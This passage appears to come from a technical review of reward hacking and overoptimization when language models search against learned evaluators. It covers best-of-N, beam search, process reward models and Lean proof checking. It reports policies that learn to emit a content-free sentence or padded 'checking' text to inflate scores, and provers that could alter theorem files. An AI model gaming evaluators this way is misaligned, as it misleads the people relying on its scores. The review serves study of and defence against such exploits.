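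All this depends on very large errors being rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors and are a poor measure of quality.

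### Losing every good path

A search that scores partial solutions can fail before it has produced any answer. Suppose step-level beam search has a 0.95 chance of keeping at least one good path each time it prunes its partial solutions. If the prunings are independent, the chance that a good path survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten of them and about 0.36 after twenty. When no good path survives, every finished solution is wrong, and even an exact checker can only reject them all. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) links this to the "curse of horizon", the tendency of long chains of decisions to amplify a learned model's errors.

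A survival rate of 0.95 requires a surprisingly accurate evaluator. Suppose a step has 16 candidates, one good and 15 dead ends. The good candidate's true score is 1 point higher than the others', and the evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The good candidate outscores any single dead end 76% of the time. But a random error can push any of the 15 dead ends above it, so it ranks first only 26% of the time and in the top four 61% of the time.

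*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* analyses mathematically how dead ends can outrank good paths. A search that keeps one candidate fails when one dead end outranks every good path, while a search that keeps four fails only if four dead ends do so at once. A wider beam reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The analysis assumes that scores are noisiest at the early steps, when the final answer is furthest away. A wrong choice early on also wastes the most work, because every later step builds on a dead end.

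Drawing more candidates at each step does not reliably help, because it adds dead ends along with good paths. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) traced more than three-quarters of the failed searches they examined to good paths being discarded. One remedy is to keep a varied set of partial solutions instead of only the highest-scoring ones. Another is backtracking, where the program occasionally erases part of the text and has the model write it again. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it discards nothing until the solutions are finished.

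### Finding convincing wrong answers

Best-of-N has a different weakness. Suppose a language model's answers to a problem fall into three groups:

| Kind of answer | Probability per sample | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.799 | 0.3 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Best-of-N returns a right answer if no sample is wrong but convincing and at least one is right. The chance that no sample is convincing and wrong is 0.999^N. This includes the cases in which all N samples are plainly wrong, which have probability 0.799^N, so the chance of a right answer is

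0.999^N − 0.799^N

An exact checker would accept any right answer among the samples, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8^N.

| N | Chance of a right answer with the evaluator | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance of a right answer with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

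Accuracy peaks at 24 samples and then falls, because each added sample makes a convincing wrong answer more likely to appear. The average score keeps rising, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show up in it. Pushing a proxy, here the score, so far that the true quality it stands for levels off or falls is called overoptimization.

The evaluator in this example would look excellent in an ordinary test. Given one right and one wrong answer, it scores the right one higher 799 times out of 800. Scoring every answer several times would not help if the convincing wrong answers get 0.95 each time.

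Real scores take more than three values. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case in which the scores of right and wrong answers follow two separate bell curves. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if right answers win more than half of all comparisons with wrong ones. With very many samples, only the top scores on each side matter, and the side with the wider spread eventually wins even if its average is lower. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

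N* = exp[(μ(right) − μ(wrong))² / (2 × (σ(wrong) − σ(right))²)]

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If right answers average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and wrong ones average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, N* is about 90. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 0.15 instead, N* is about 66 million, and no practical search would ever get there. A modest difference in spread can therefore decide whether anyone sees accuracy fall.

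In use, nobody knows which answers are right, so Yano and colleagues estimate N* from the scores alone. They fit two bell curves to the scores, treat the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stop sampling once N reaches the estimate. This works only if right answers score higher on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the evaluator's usual inputs. Too large a penalty would reject unusual answers that are right along with the suspicious ones.

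*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows a similar decline in robot control. A program samples N possible actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers deliberately introduced various errors into the evaluator. With one of these errors, the robot safely completed 82% of safety tasks at N = 30 but 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly. With a perfect evaluator, a larger N raised safe completion across all their cases from 43.8% to 49.8%.

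### The overoptimization curve

Measuring overoptimization directly would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They defined its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, holding back a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then generated answers, best-of-N selected the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored that answer.

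To measure how hard best-of-N optimizes, they used its distance from the original policy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under best-of-N and its probability under the policy, and KL is the average over the answers that best-of-N returns. The formula they used is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. The distance is 0 for N = 1, 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000, so it grows very slowly compared with the number of samples.

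Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. But the formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that samples rarely repeat, as is usual for long texts.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows the curve

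R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here R is the improvement over the policy's average answer, and α and β depend on the proxy. The reward rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, R is 0.83 at N = 10, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, and drops to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. The researchers chose the form of the curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well in a new experiment with N up to 60,000.

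Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Under the assumptions of the formula for noisy scores, random errors alone cannot produce this curve, because the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore use noise to explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, and attribute most of the later fall to extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this happens when optimization goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal are related. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training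 data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and strong selection then finds answers that are far too long.

The gold model is itself learned, so the curve leaves out any difference between that model's scores and what people actually want. The experiment covered best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but not tree search. Those two methods peaked at very different KL distances, so one can't predict where a tree search will peak from its KL distance alone.

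### A search and an opponent

The Go failure is most like the search for convincing wrong answers, because KataGo overrates the ring consistently rather than at random. KataGo also passed over moves that would have saved the ring, much as a beam search discards good paths, but it did so because of the same consistent error.

In the example with three kinds of answer, best-of-N always draws from the same policy, so one sample in 1,000 is convincing and wrong however long the search runs. A tree search can reach such answers sooner because it concentrates on high-scoring branches. But both methods only maximize the score, so they find the evaluator's errors by accident, and they carry nothing about those errors over to the next problem unless someone trains the model on the results.

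By contrast, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained was rewarded for winning, so it learned to steer games into the positions that KataGo misjudges. If an opponent could replace plainly wrong answers in the example with convincing wrong ones, so that the convincing ones rose from 1 in 1,000 of all answers to 1 in 10, best-of-10 would be right 32% of the time instead of 88%.

Looking further ahead contributed little to the adversary's success. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More visits did not help and may have hurt. The adversary had learned the weakness in training, so it did not need to rediscover it in each game.

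In the example, best-of-N becomes less accurate as the number of samples increases beyond 24, whereas more search by KataGo helped it somewhat, because a deep enough search reaches the capture of the ring. A search over written reasoning can also reach the end of a solution, but without an answer key or a checker, there is no way to tell at that point that the answer is wrong.

Reinforcement learning against a learned evaluator falls between a search and an opponent. It makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the policy can learn to repeat an error that once earned a high score, as the adversary learned to repeat the ring. But the policy is still rewarded for the evaluator's score, not for defeating the evaluator, so it has no incentive to prefer a wrong answer to a right one with the same score. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively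 manipulates the evaluator. They considered the models in their experiments too weak for that, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

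## Do language models that search against learned evaluators exploit their errors?

When language models search over reasoning steps, the failure researchers have measured most clearly is losing good partial solutions. Researchers have also found wrong answers that a process reward model (PRM) scores above right ones, but they did so by training a policy against the PRM or by editing solutions, not by tree search. In best-of-N experiments on general text, true quality rose and then fell as N increased. Researchers saw no such fall in a mathematics test with up to 200 solutions per problem.

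### Where search falls behind sampling

Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 problems from MATH. The policies were Mistral and DeepSeekMath, two open 7-billion-parameter models, which they first trained on each problem set. They then trained two evaluators of the same size for each policy, a value model that learned from the final answers of the policy's own solutions and a PRM that learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

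The comparison measured coverage, with both methods returning the same number of finished solutions. The beam search sampled eight versions of the next step for every partial solution it kept, so a search that returned 32 solutions selected from 256 candidates in each round. It therefore generated roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling, which should have helped it.

The table gives the results for DeepSeekMath as differences in coverage, in percentage points. A plus sign means that search did better.

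| MATH problems | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
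| Level 5, absent from training | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Search beat plain sampling at every level with one finished solution, because the evaluator could pick the best of eight candidates at each step, but trailed at every level with 32. On MATH, search guided by the value model had already lost its lead at four solutions. Its coverage kept growing after that, but more slowly than that of plain sampling.

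Coverage did sometimes fall in a second experiment, which increased the number of candidates per round but always kept eight partial solutions. The extra candidates included more good paths, but the evaluators were no better at finding them. Yu and colleagues also examined the first round alone, with 256 candidates, and found that the evaluators still missed many of the good paths even when they could keep 16 candidates.

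Snell and colleagues found that search helps most on moderately hard problems. That was also true here with one finished solution. With 32 solutions, search lost far more on the harder levels than on the easy ones, although people most want it to help on hard problems.

The last two rows of the table show results on unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues left one difficulty level out of the training data and tested on that level. In all four comparisons with 32 solutions, the gap was wider than for models that had trained on that level, by 1.3 to 8.9 points. The policy had not trained on these problems either, so the evaluator's unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

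The problem is probably smaller for newer evaluators than the PRM's very large deficits suggest. Yu and colleagues note that the Math-Shepherd labels are noisy and that some steps have no label.

### Discarded paths, and ways to keep them

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They had the policy complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as good if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the policy wrote no good candidates in some round, and to selection if it wrote some but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77–89% of the failures, most often in rounds where good candidates were rare. They did not repeat this analysis for the PRM.

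These results show that the search discards good paths. They don't show that it favors wrong answers that the evaluator scores highly, because an evaluator that scored at random would discard good paths too. Coverage can't detect this problem, since it would count a search as a success even if it returned one right answer and 31 wrong ones with higher scores. Sampling would also not necessarily give a user more right answers, because something still has to pick the right one out of 32.

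Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the value model. The first keeps candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more even. The second has the policy finish each candidate once and then scores the candidate by

λ × r + (1 − λ) × v

where v is the value model's score for the partial solution and r is its score for the finished one. The table shows how much each change raised the share of rounds in which the search kept a good path, in percentage points.

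| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, absent from training | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

Random choice takes almost no extra computation, while the other method requires the policy to finish all 64 candidates in every round. Yu and colleagues measured only these selection rounds, not final coverage, so it is unclear how many more problems either change would solve.

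The gains at T = 10 are surprising because the choice is then almost completely random. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate with the highest possible score is only about 1.11 times (e^0.1) as likely to be picked as one with the lowest. Yet sampling this way kept a good path more often than taking the value model's top eight. One plausible reason is that the top eight often resemble one another, so if the model is wrong about one, it is wrong about most of them. Variety also helps on this measure, because only one of the eight paths has to be good.

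*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* presents a beam search that looks for variety without ignoring the scores. From the candidates, it picks the set with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated solutions to 1 for identical ones.

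Suppose the search can keep two of three partial solutions: X, which scores 0.90, a near copy Y, which scores 0.88, and an unrelated Z, which scores 0.80. With B = 0.3, X and Y get a combined value of 1.78 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.18, while X and Z get 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps X and Z.

If the PRM makes similar errors on similar solutions and B limits the size of those errors, this penalty equals the maximum amount by which the PRM could have overrated the whole set. The search is then pessimistic, picking the set whose worst-case true score is highest. In practice nobody knows the right B, so the program estimates it from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

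In tests with two small policies and two budgets, the penalty raised beam search's accuracy on MATH by 0.6 to 4.4 points and put it 0.4 to 4.4 points ahead of best-of-N. On GSM8K, the penalty changed beam search's accuracy by −0.2 to +1.8 points. Computing the penalty added about 0.27% to the running time with 16 solutions, so even a small gain justifies using it.

The researchers also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, ordinary beam search lost 17% of its accuracy and the modified search lost 5%. Noise that large hides most real differences between scores, so most of ordinary beam search's accuracy probably came from the policy. However, the noise was independent for each score, so this test does not show how well the penalty handles an error that the PRM repeats.

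### Making the scores steadier

A search can also lose good paths because an evaluator's scores are erratic. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang et al.) attributes the erratic scoring partly to chance in the training labels, which come from a few sampled solutions.

They used temporal-difference training to reduce its influence. Each label becomes a blend of the final outcome and the model's own estimates for later steps of the same solution. With three steps to go and a setting of λ = 0.8, the label is

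0.2 × v₁ + 0.16 × v₂ + 0.64 × outcome

where v₁ and v₂ are the estimates after the next two steps. If these are 0.7 and 0.8, the label is 0.91 when the solution succeeds and 0.27 when it fails, instead of 1 and 0. The drawback is that errors in the model's own estimates now enter its training.

Wang and colleagues also averaged the scores of two evaluators. Best-first search with merged paraphrases solved 83.6% of GSM8K. Accuracy rose to 84.3% with temporal-difference training, 84.8% with a second evaluator, and 85.2% with both, while the number of tokens the policy generated barely changed.

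On MATH, they tested only the second evaluator. Best-first search without merging improved from 38.2% to 38.8%, or three more problems out of 500, and generated 17% more tokens. MCTS improved from 37.4% to 39.4% and generated 13% more. These token counts exclude the second evaluator's work, which doubles the computation needed for scoring.

Averaging cannot remove errors that both evaluators share.

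### Pushing a PRM's score harder

One way to test for exploitation is to raise the evaluator's score and see whether accuracy falls. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* reports experiments that allow this comparison, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its companion PRM on 23 problem sets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
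|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Greedy search, adaptive number of candidates | 71.4% | 143 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Greedy search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step. Increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 selected more strongly for high scores and more than tripled the amount of text generated, but accuracy stayed about the same. The adaptive version, which keeps sampling until the expected rise in the score no longer justifies generating another candidate, did no better. Stronger selection for high scores had stopped improving accuracy, but it did not clearly reduce it.

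On average across the problem sets, at least one of eight sampled solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so the policy could have supplied more correct answers. The problem was the PRM's scores. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was weaker on problem sets that the PRM had not trained on.

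Best-first search reached the end of a solution only 53% of the time, which accounts for much of its low average accuracy. MCTS scored 31.7% on one set of science and mathematics questions where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would have a slightly higher average than best-of-8 (73.0% to 72.6%), but it would still have used about 11 times as many tokens.

The clearest loss of accuracy came when best-of-8 added up the step scores. Accuracy dropped to 67.6%, below that of a majority vote with no evaluator. A sum grows with every extra step, so this rule favours long solutions over correct ones. Averaging the step scores gave 72.1%, and taking the minimum gave 72.2%.

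### Wrong solutions that score higher than right ones

Scoring a solution by the average or the minimum of its step scores looks equally good in that test, but the two methods differ greatly when someone deliberately looks for errors. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct GSM8K solutions and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. With the same Qwen PRM, they found 44 such edits under averaging and only one under the minimum. The largest rise under averaging was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

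The search tried five kinds of edit in five sizes and kept the most successful edit in each of the 25 combinations. One kind adds confident but unfounded conclusions, and another repeats the wrong answer as if that were evidence. Padding, which adds plausible sentences that seem to check the result, worked best against the average.

Adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average score of r changes the average by

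m/(k + m) × (u − r)

Suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.8. Changing the last step to give a wrong answer lowers that step's score to 0.4 and the average to 0.70. Adding six sentences of "checking" that score 0.98 each then raises the average by 6/10 × 0.28, or about 0.17, to 0.87, which is higher than the correct solution's 0.80. The padding doesn't raise the wrong solution's minimum score, which stays at 0.4.

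Padding is a risk for searches that average step scores, as the beam searches in *Mitigating Over-Optimization* did with another PRM. But the risk also depends on the evaluator. With a PRM from the RLHFlow project, the largest rise in score that Shihab and Afrin found from padding was 0.005.

They also tried to repair the Qwen PRM by training it to score each edited solution below the correct original. In their main experiment, the share of attacks that worked fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest rise in score fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. In a separate repetition, a new search found one working edit instead of 44. The PRM's accuracy in choosing among four solutions did not fall, so the main drawback is the work of finding the attacks and training on them.

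This repair has the same limitation as the Go defences, which stopped known attacks but not new variants. Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing some share of the combinations does not limit how bad the worst remaining one is. In a simulation with 576 combinations, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the original worst after 96% of them had been repaired.

The researchers made the edits themselves, so the experiment shows that convincing wrong solutions exist but doesn't show how often a language model would write them.

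### Training a policy against a PRM

A policy can learn to write high-scoring wrong solutions if the PRM's score is its only reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this after trying two milder kinds of pressure. They used the same Qwen PRM and two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers first made fixed changes to existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution should barely affect its score, and it changed the average by 0.02 or less. But deleting the question lowered the average by only 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for the larger Skywork PRM, although nobody can judge a solution without knowing the problem. Inserting a false assumption into a step lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average.

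They then used the PRMs' weights to find 100 tokens of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME problems. The table shows how this text affected the scores of eight flawed solutions to other AIME problems.

| PRM | Average score before | Average score with the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

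The text that inflated the smallest PRM's scores consisted mostly of formatting marks and words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork PRM was much less vulnerable, which suggests that size helps. The result for the Qwen PRM is harder to interpret, because the method failed to find text that raised its scores, but such text may still exist. Even on the solutions used to find the text, its average score dropped from 0.658 to 0.437.

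In the last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This output makes no mathematical claim and so contains no wrong step, which means a PRM that checks for the first error does not lower its score.

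The Skywork policy had learned a more elaborate exploit. Its solutions to new problems scored an average of 0.641, up from 0.246 before training. When another language model rephrased them without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording alone.

These are clear cases of a policy exploiting an evaluator, but they show little about how much exploitation can reduce accuracy. The small model could solve hardly any AIME problems, so its accuracy could barely fall. Tree search would also not reproduce these results exactly, because it leaves the policy unchanged and can reject text that contains no answer.

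Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses and checking final answers as well as steps, but they did not test either idea. Combining different PRMs should help more than averaging two trained on the same labels, because the latter are more likely to share errors.

### When should best-of-N stop?

Best-of-N also leaves the policy unchanged, but it can still reduce true quality on general text. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used much the same method as Gao and colleagues, with a learned "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests, and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models chose among them.

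In the runs that showed overoptimization, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as N grew, while the proxy's score kept rising. Other proxies were so poor that any selection with them gave worse answers than picking one at random. Such small proxies, some trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong, probably make the problem look worse than it is with a good evaluator.

A more controlled experiment shows that best-of-N can exploit a proxy reward's errors even when they affect only a small share of answers. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one request and built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its own highest-scoring answers, whose order it reversed. If the top 5% are affected, best-of-N picks one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for N = 10 and 92% for N = 50.

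The simplest remedy is to stop the search earlier. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows, so a program can find the best N without testing every value. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It uses them to estimate the true reward of an answer at each percentile of the proxy's ranking, then calculates where a larger N stops helping.

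Suppose the true quality of an answer equals its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 1% are worthless. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N + 1)

This is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten answers, and falls to 0.36 for 100. Stopping at ten avoids the decline and saves 90 samples.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. In the controlled experiment with errors in the top 5%, the tuned version achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

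Both versions need true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger evaluator that is too expensive for everyday use, but that evaluator can also be wrong. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues does not need true scores.

Another option is to be pessimistic about high scores that the evaluator may have got wrong. According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang and others, 2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large and counters it with rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each answer by a rule instead of always taking the top one. Khalaf and colleagues note that existing remedies of this kind need extra samples or additional estimates of how far the selected answers depart from the policy's usual ones. Soft best-of-N needs neither, but it does need a well-chosen temperature.

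### When more samples made the choice easier

More samples do not always make it harder for an evaluator to choose correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro chose more accurately among its own solutions as their number grew to 200. To separate choosing from generating, they looked only at problems with at least one right answer among the samples. They also excluded problems that a majority vote solved.

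They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some reach the right answer but skip an important step, which makes them hard to confirm. A larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution with complete and clear reasoning, and that solution gets a very high score, which put the best correct solutions further ahead of the best wrong ones.

With 200 solutions per problem, this method solved 97 of 140 reasoning puzzles, compared with 75 for a majority vote. On MATH the lead was much smaller, at 467 to 460 out of 500. When several solutions had nearly the same score, the model compared them in pairs. Language models often overlook an error until something shows them where it is, and a disagreement between two solutions does that. However, the method takes a lot of compute because the model checks every solution many times.

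The result is good evidence that overoptimization is not inevitable at practical sample sizes, but it doesn't rule out performance falling with more samples. If a convincing wrong answer turns up once in 10,000 samples, a set of 200 would contain one only about 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues scored only complete solutions, so a tree search that used the same evaluator on partial solutions could still discard good paths.

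Newer evaluators still make errors that a longer search could find. Even leading models of mid-2026 accepted many of the invalid proofs that Kong and colleagues gave them. MiniMax scores each proof with several configurations of judges and takes the lowest score, which is meant to make such errors harder to exploit but requires more evaluator calls per proof.

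## What can still be exploited when the proof checker is exact?

A proof checker checks only whether a file proves a given formal statement from the permitted assumptions. A wrong result can still get through if the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant, or if the checking software has a bug. The learned evaluators that guide the search also make mistakes, but these waste computation and don't produce false proofs.

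### Proofs of the wrong statement

Erdős problem 125, one of the nine that AlphaProof Nexus solved, is whether a certain set of numbers has positive density, and "density" has several meanings. A set's natural density is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to N approaches as N grows, and some sets have none. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up one in nine of the numbers up to 999 but 56% of those up to 1,999, and their share keeps swinging between these levels as N grows. They have no natural density, but their lower density, the level to which the share keeps falling back, is 1/9. Proving that a set has no positive natural density can therefore be a much weaker result than proving that its lower density is zero.

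Tsoukalas and colleagues found that Nexus had proved versions of problems 125 and 741(i) that used natural density. The proofs were valid, but the problems were meant to concern lower density and upper density respectively. After people corrected the statements, Nexus solved the corrected versions too.

A missing condition can do more damage. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions is an open problem about which spaces are really spheres. Its formal version in *Formal Conjectures* left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Mathematicians take this for granted, but without it the statement also covers spaces in which a point has a double and every neighbourhood of one overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 found a short disproof of this version, but the disproof has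 no bearing on the real conjecture.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts its 291 corrected misformalizations by where the error arose:

| Source of the error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket put an equation inside a limit instead of after it |
| Lean's conventions | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" was false for every polynomial, because Lean also counts the zeros above its highest power |
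| Translation of the mathematics | 140 | The formal version left out a condition that was in the text |
| Unwritten conventions in the text | 23 | A question meant for large N covered every N |
| Misreporting in the literature | 15 | A later text dropped the "at most" from an earlier one |
| The original mathematics | 1 | A missing upper limit made Erdős problem 728 trivial |

The first three rows, 87% of the cases, are mistakes in translating a sound text into Lean. The other cases are harder for a Lean expert to fix because the text itself is incomplete or wrong.

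Even without looking for such errors, a search finds them far more often than their number would suggest, because an error can make a hard problem easy. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open statements, of which 50 are easy because they are misstated. If a prover settles 60% of the easy ones and 1% of the others, it produces 30 results about misstated statements and about 10 real discoveries. The misstated ones make up 5% of the collection but account for about three-quarters of the results. This helps explain why AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs have exposed so many misformalizations in *Formal Conjectures*. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect, because it often picks convincing wrong answers even when they are rare among the candidates.

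Questions that ask for a value can also be exploited, because the system fills in part of the statement itself. If a question asks for the smallest number with some property, the system could enter "the smallest number with this property" and prove the result trivially. Lean can confirm that the answer is correct but not that it is informative. Moalla and colleagues do not count such answers as solutions. They fix the answer in advance where they can, and drop the question where fixing the answer would remove the mathematical challenge.

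### How people check the statement

One safeguard is the test lemma, a simple fact that should hold if the definitions are right. For the integer-sequence conjectures, Gemini translated all 492 statements into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, Nexus had to prove that the formal definition gave the known first terms of the sequence.

Test lemmas can catch a common mistake. Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. For n = 0 to 4, the formula n² − 3n + 3 should give 3, 1, 1, 3, 7, but with Lean's natural numbers it gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 7. A test lemma stating that the second term is 1 would have no proof, exposing the mistake. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements of various kinds, and 98% of them have proofs.

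Test lemmas mainly check definitions, so they can miss an error in the statement that uses those definitions. For example, listing the first members of the set in problem 125 would not have shown that the statement used the wrong density.

Expert review can catch such errors. *Formal Conjectures* requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review a statement before it is accepted, and requires another inspection when a system settles an open conjecture. Each time Nexus solved an Erdős problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture.

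Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two classes of functions are the same. Nexus first solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had intended complex-valued ones. Nexus could not immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, the researchers wrote it in Lean, and Nexus proved that it worked.

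Review does not catch all errors in formal statements. An audit of the 100 solved statements on which AlphaProof and h1 were compared found 14 that did not match their sources, and there may be more. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four were impossible to prove, so they could only lower a system's score. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could earn a system undeserved credit. An extra assumption in the formal version of Erdős problem 124 turned out to be harmless because Aristotle's proof did not use it.

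It also helps if the people who announce a result did not write its formal statement. For its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI used the statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

A different check makes sure that the system has not altered the statement during its work. Provers such as h1 edit the file that contains the theorem, so a file that compiles could have a changed assumption or a weaker conclusion. Moalla and colleagues handle this in three steps:

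1. They compile the original statement separately and keep the result where the language model cannot reach it.
2. They compile the submitted file in a fresh environment without network access.
3. A program called SafeVerify compares the two, checks which assumptions the proof relies on, and runs the new parts through Lean's kernel again.

Nexus also uses SafeVerify. If a prover's file fails the check at the end of an episode, the basic agent goes back to the previous version. But the check cannot detect a misformalization, because a file that preserves a wrong statement passes.

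### Assumptions and bugs

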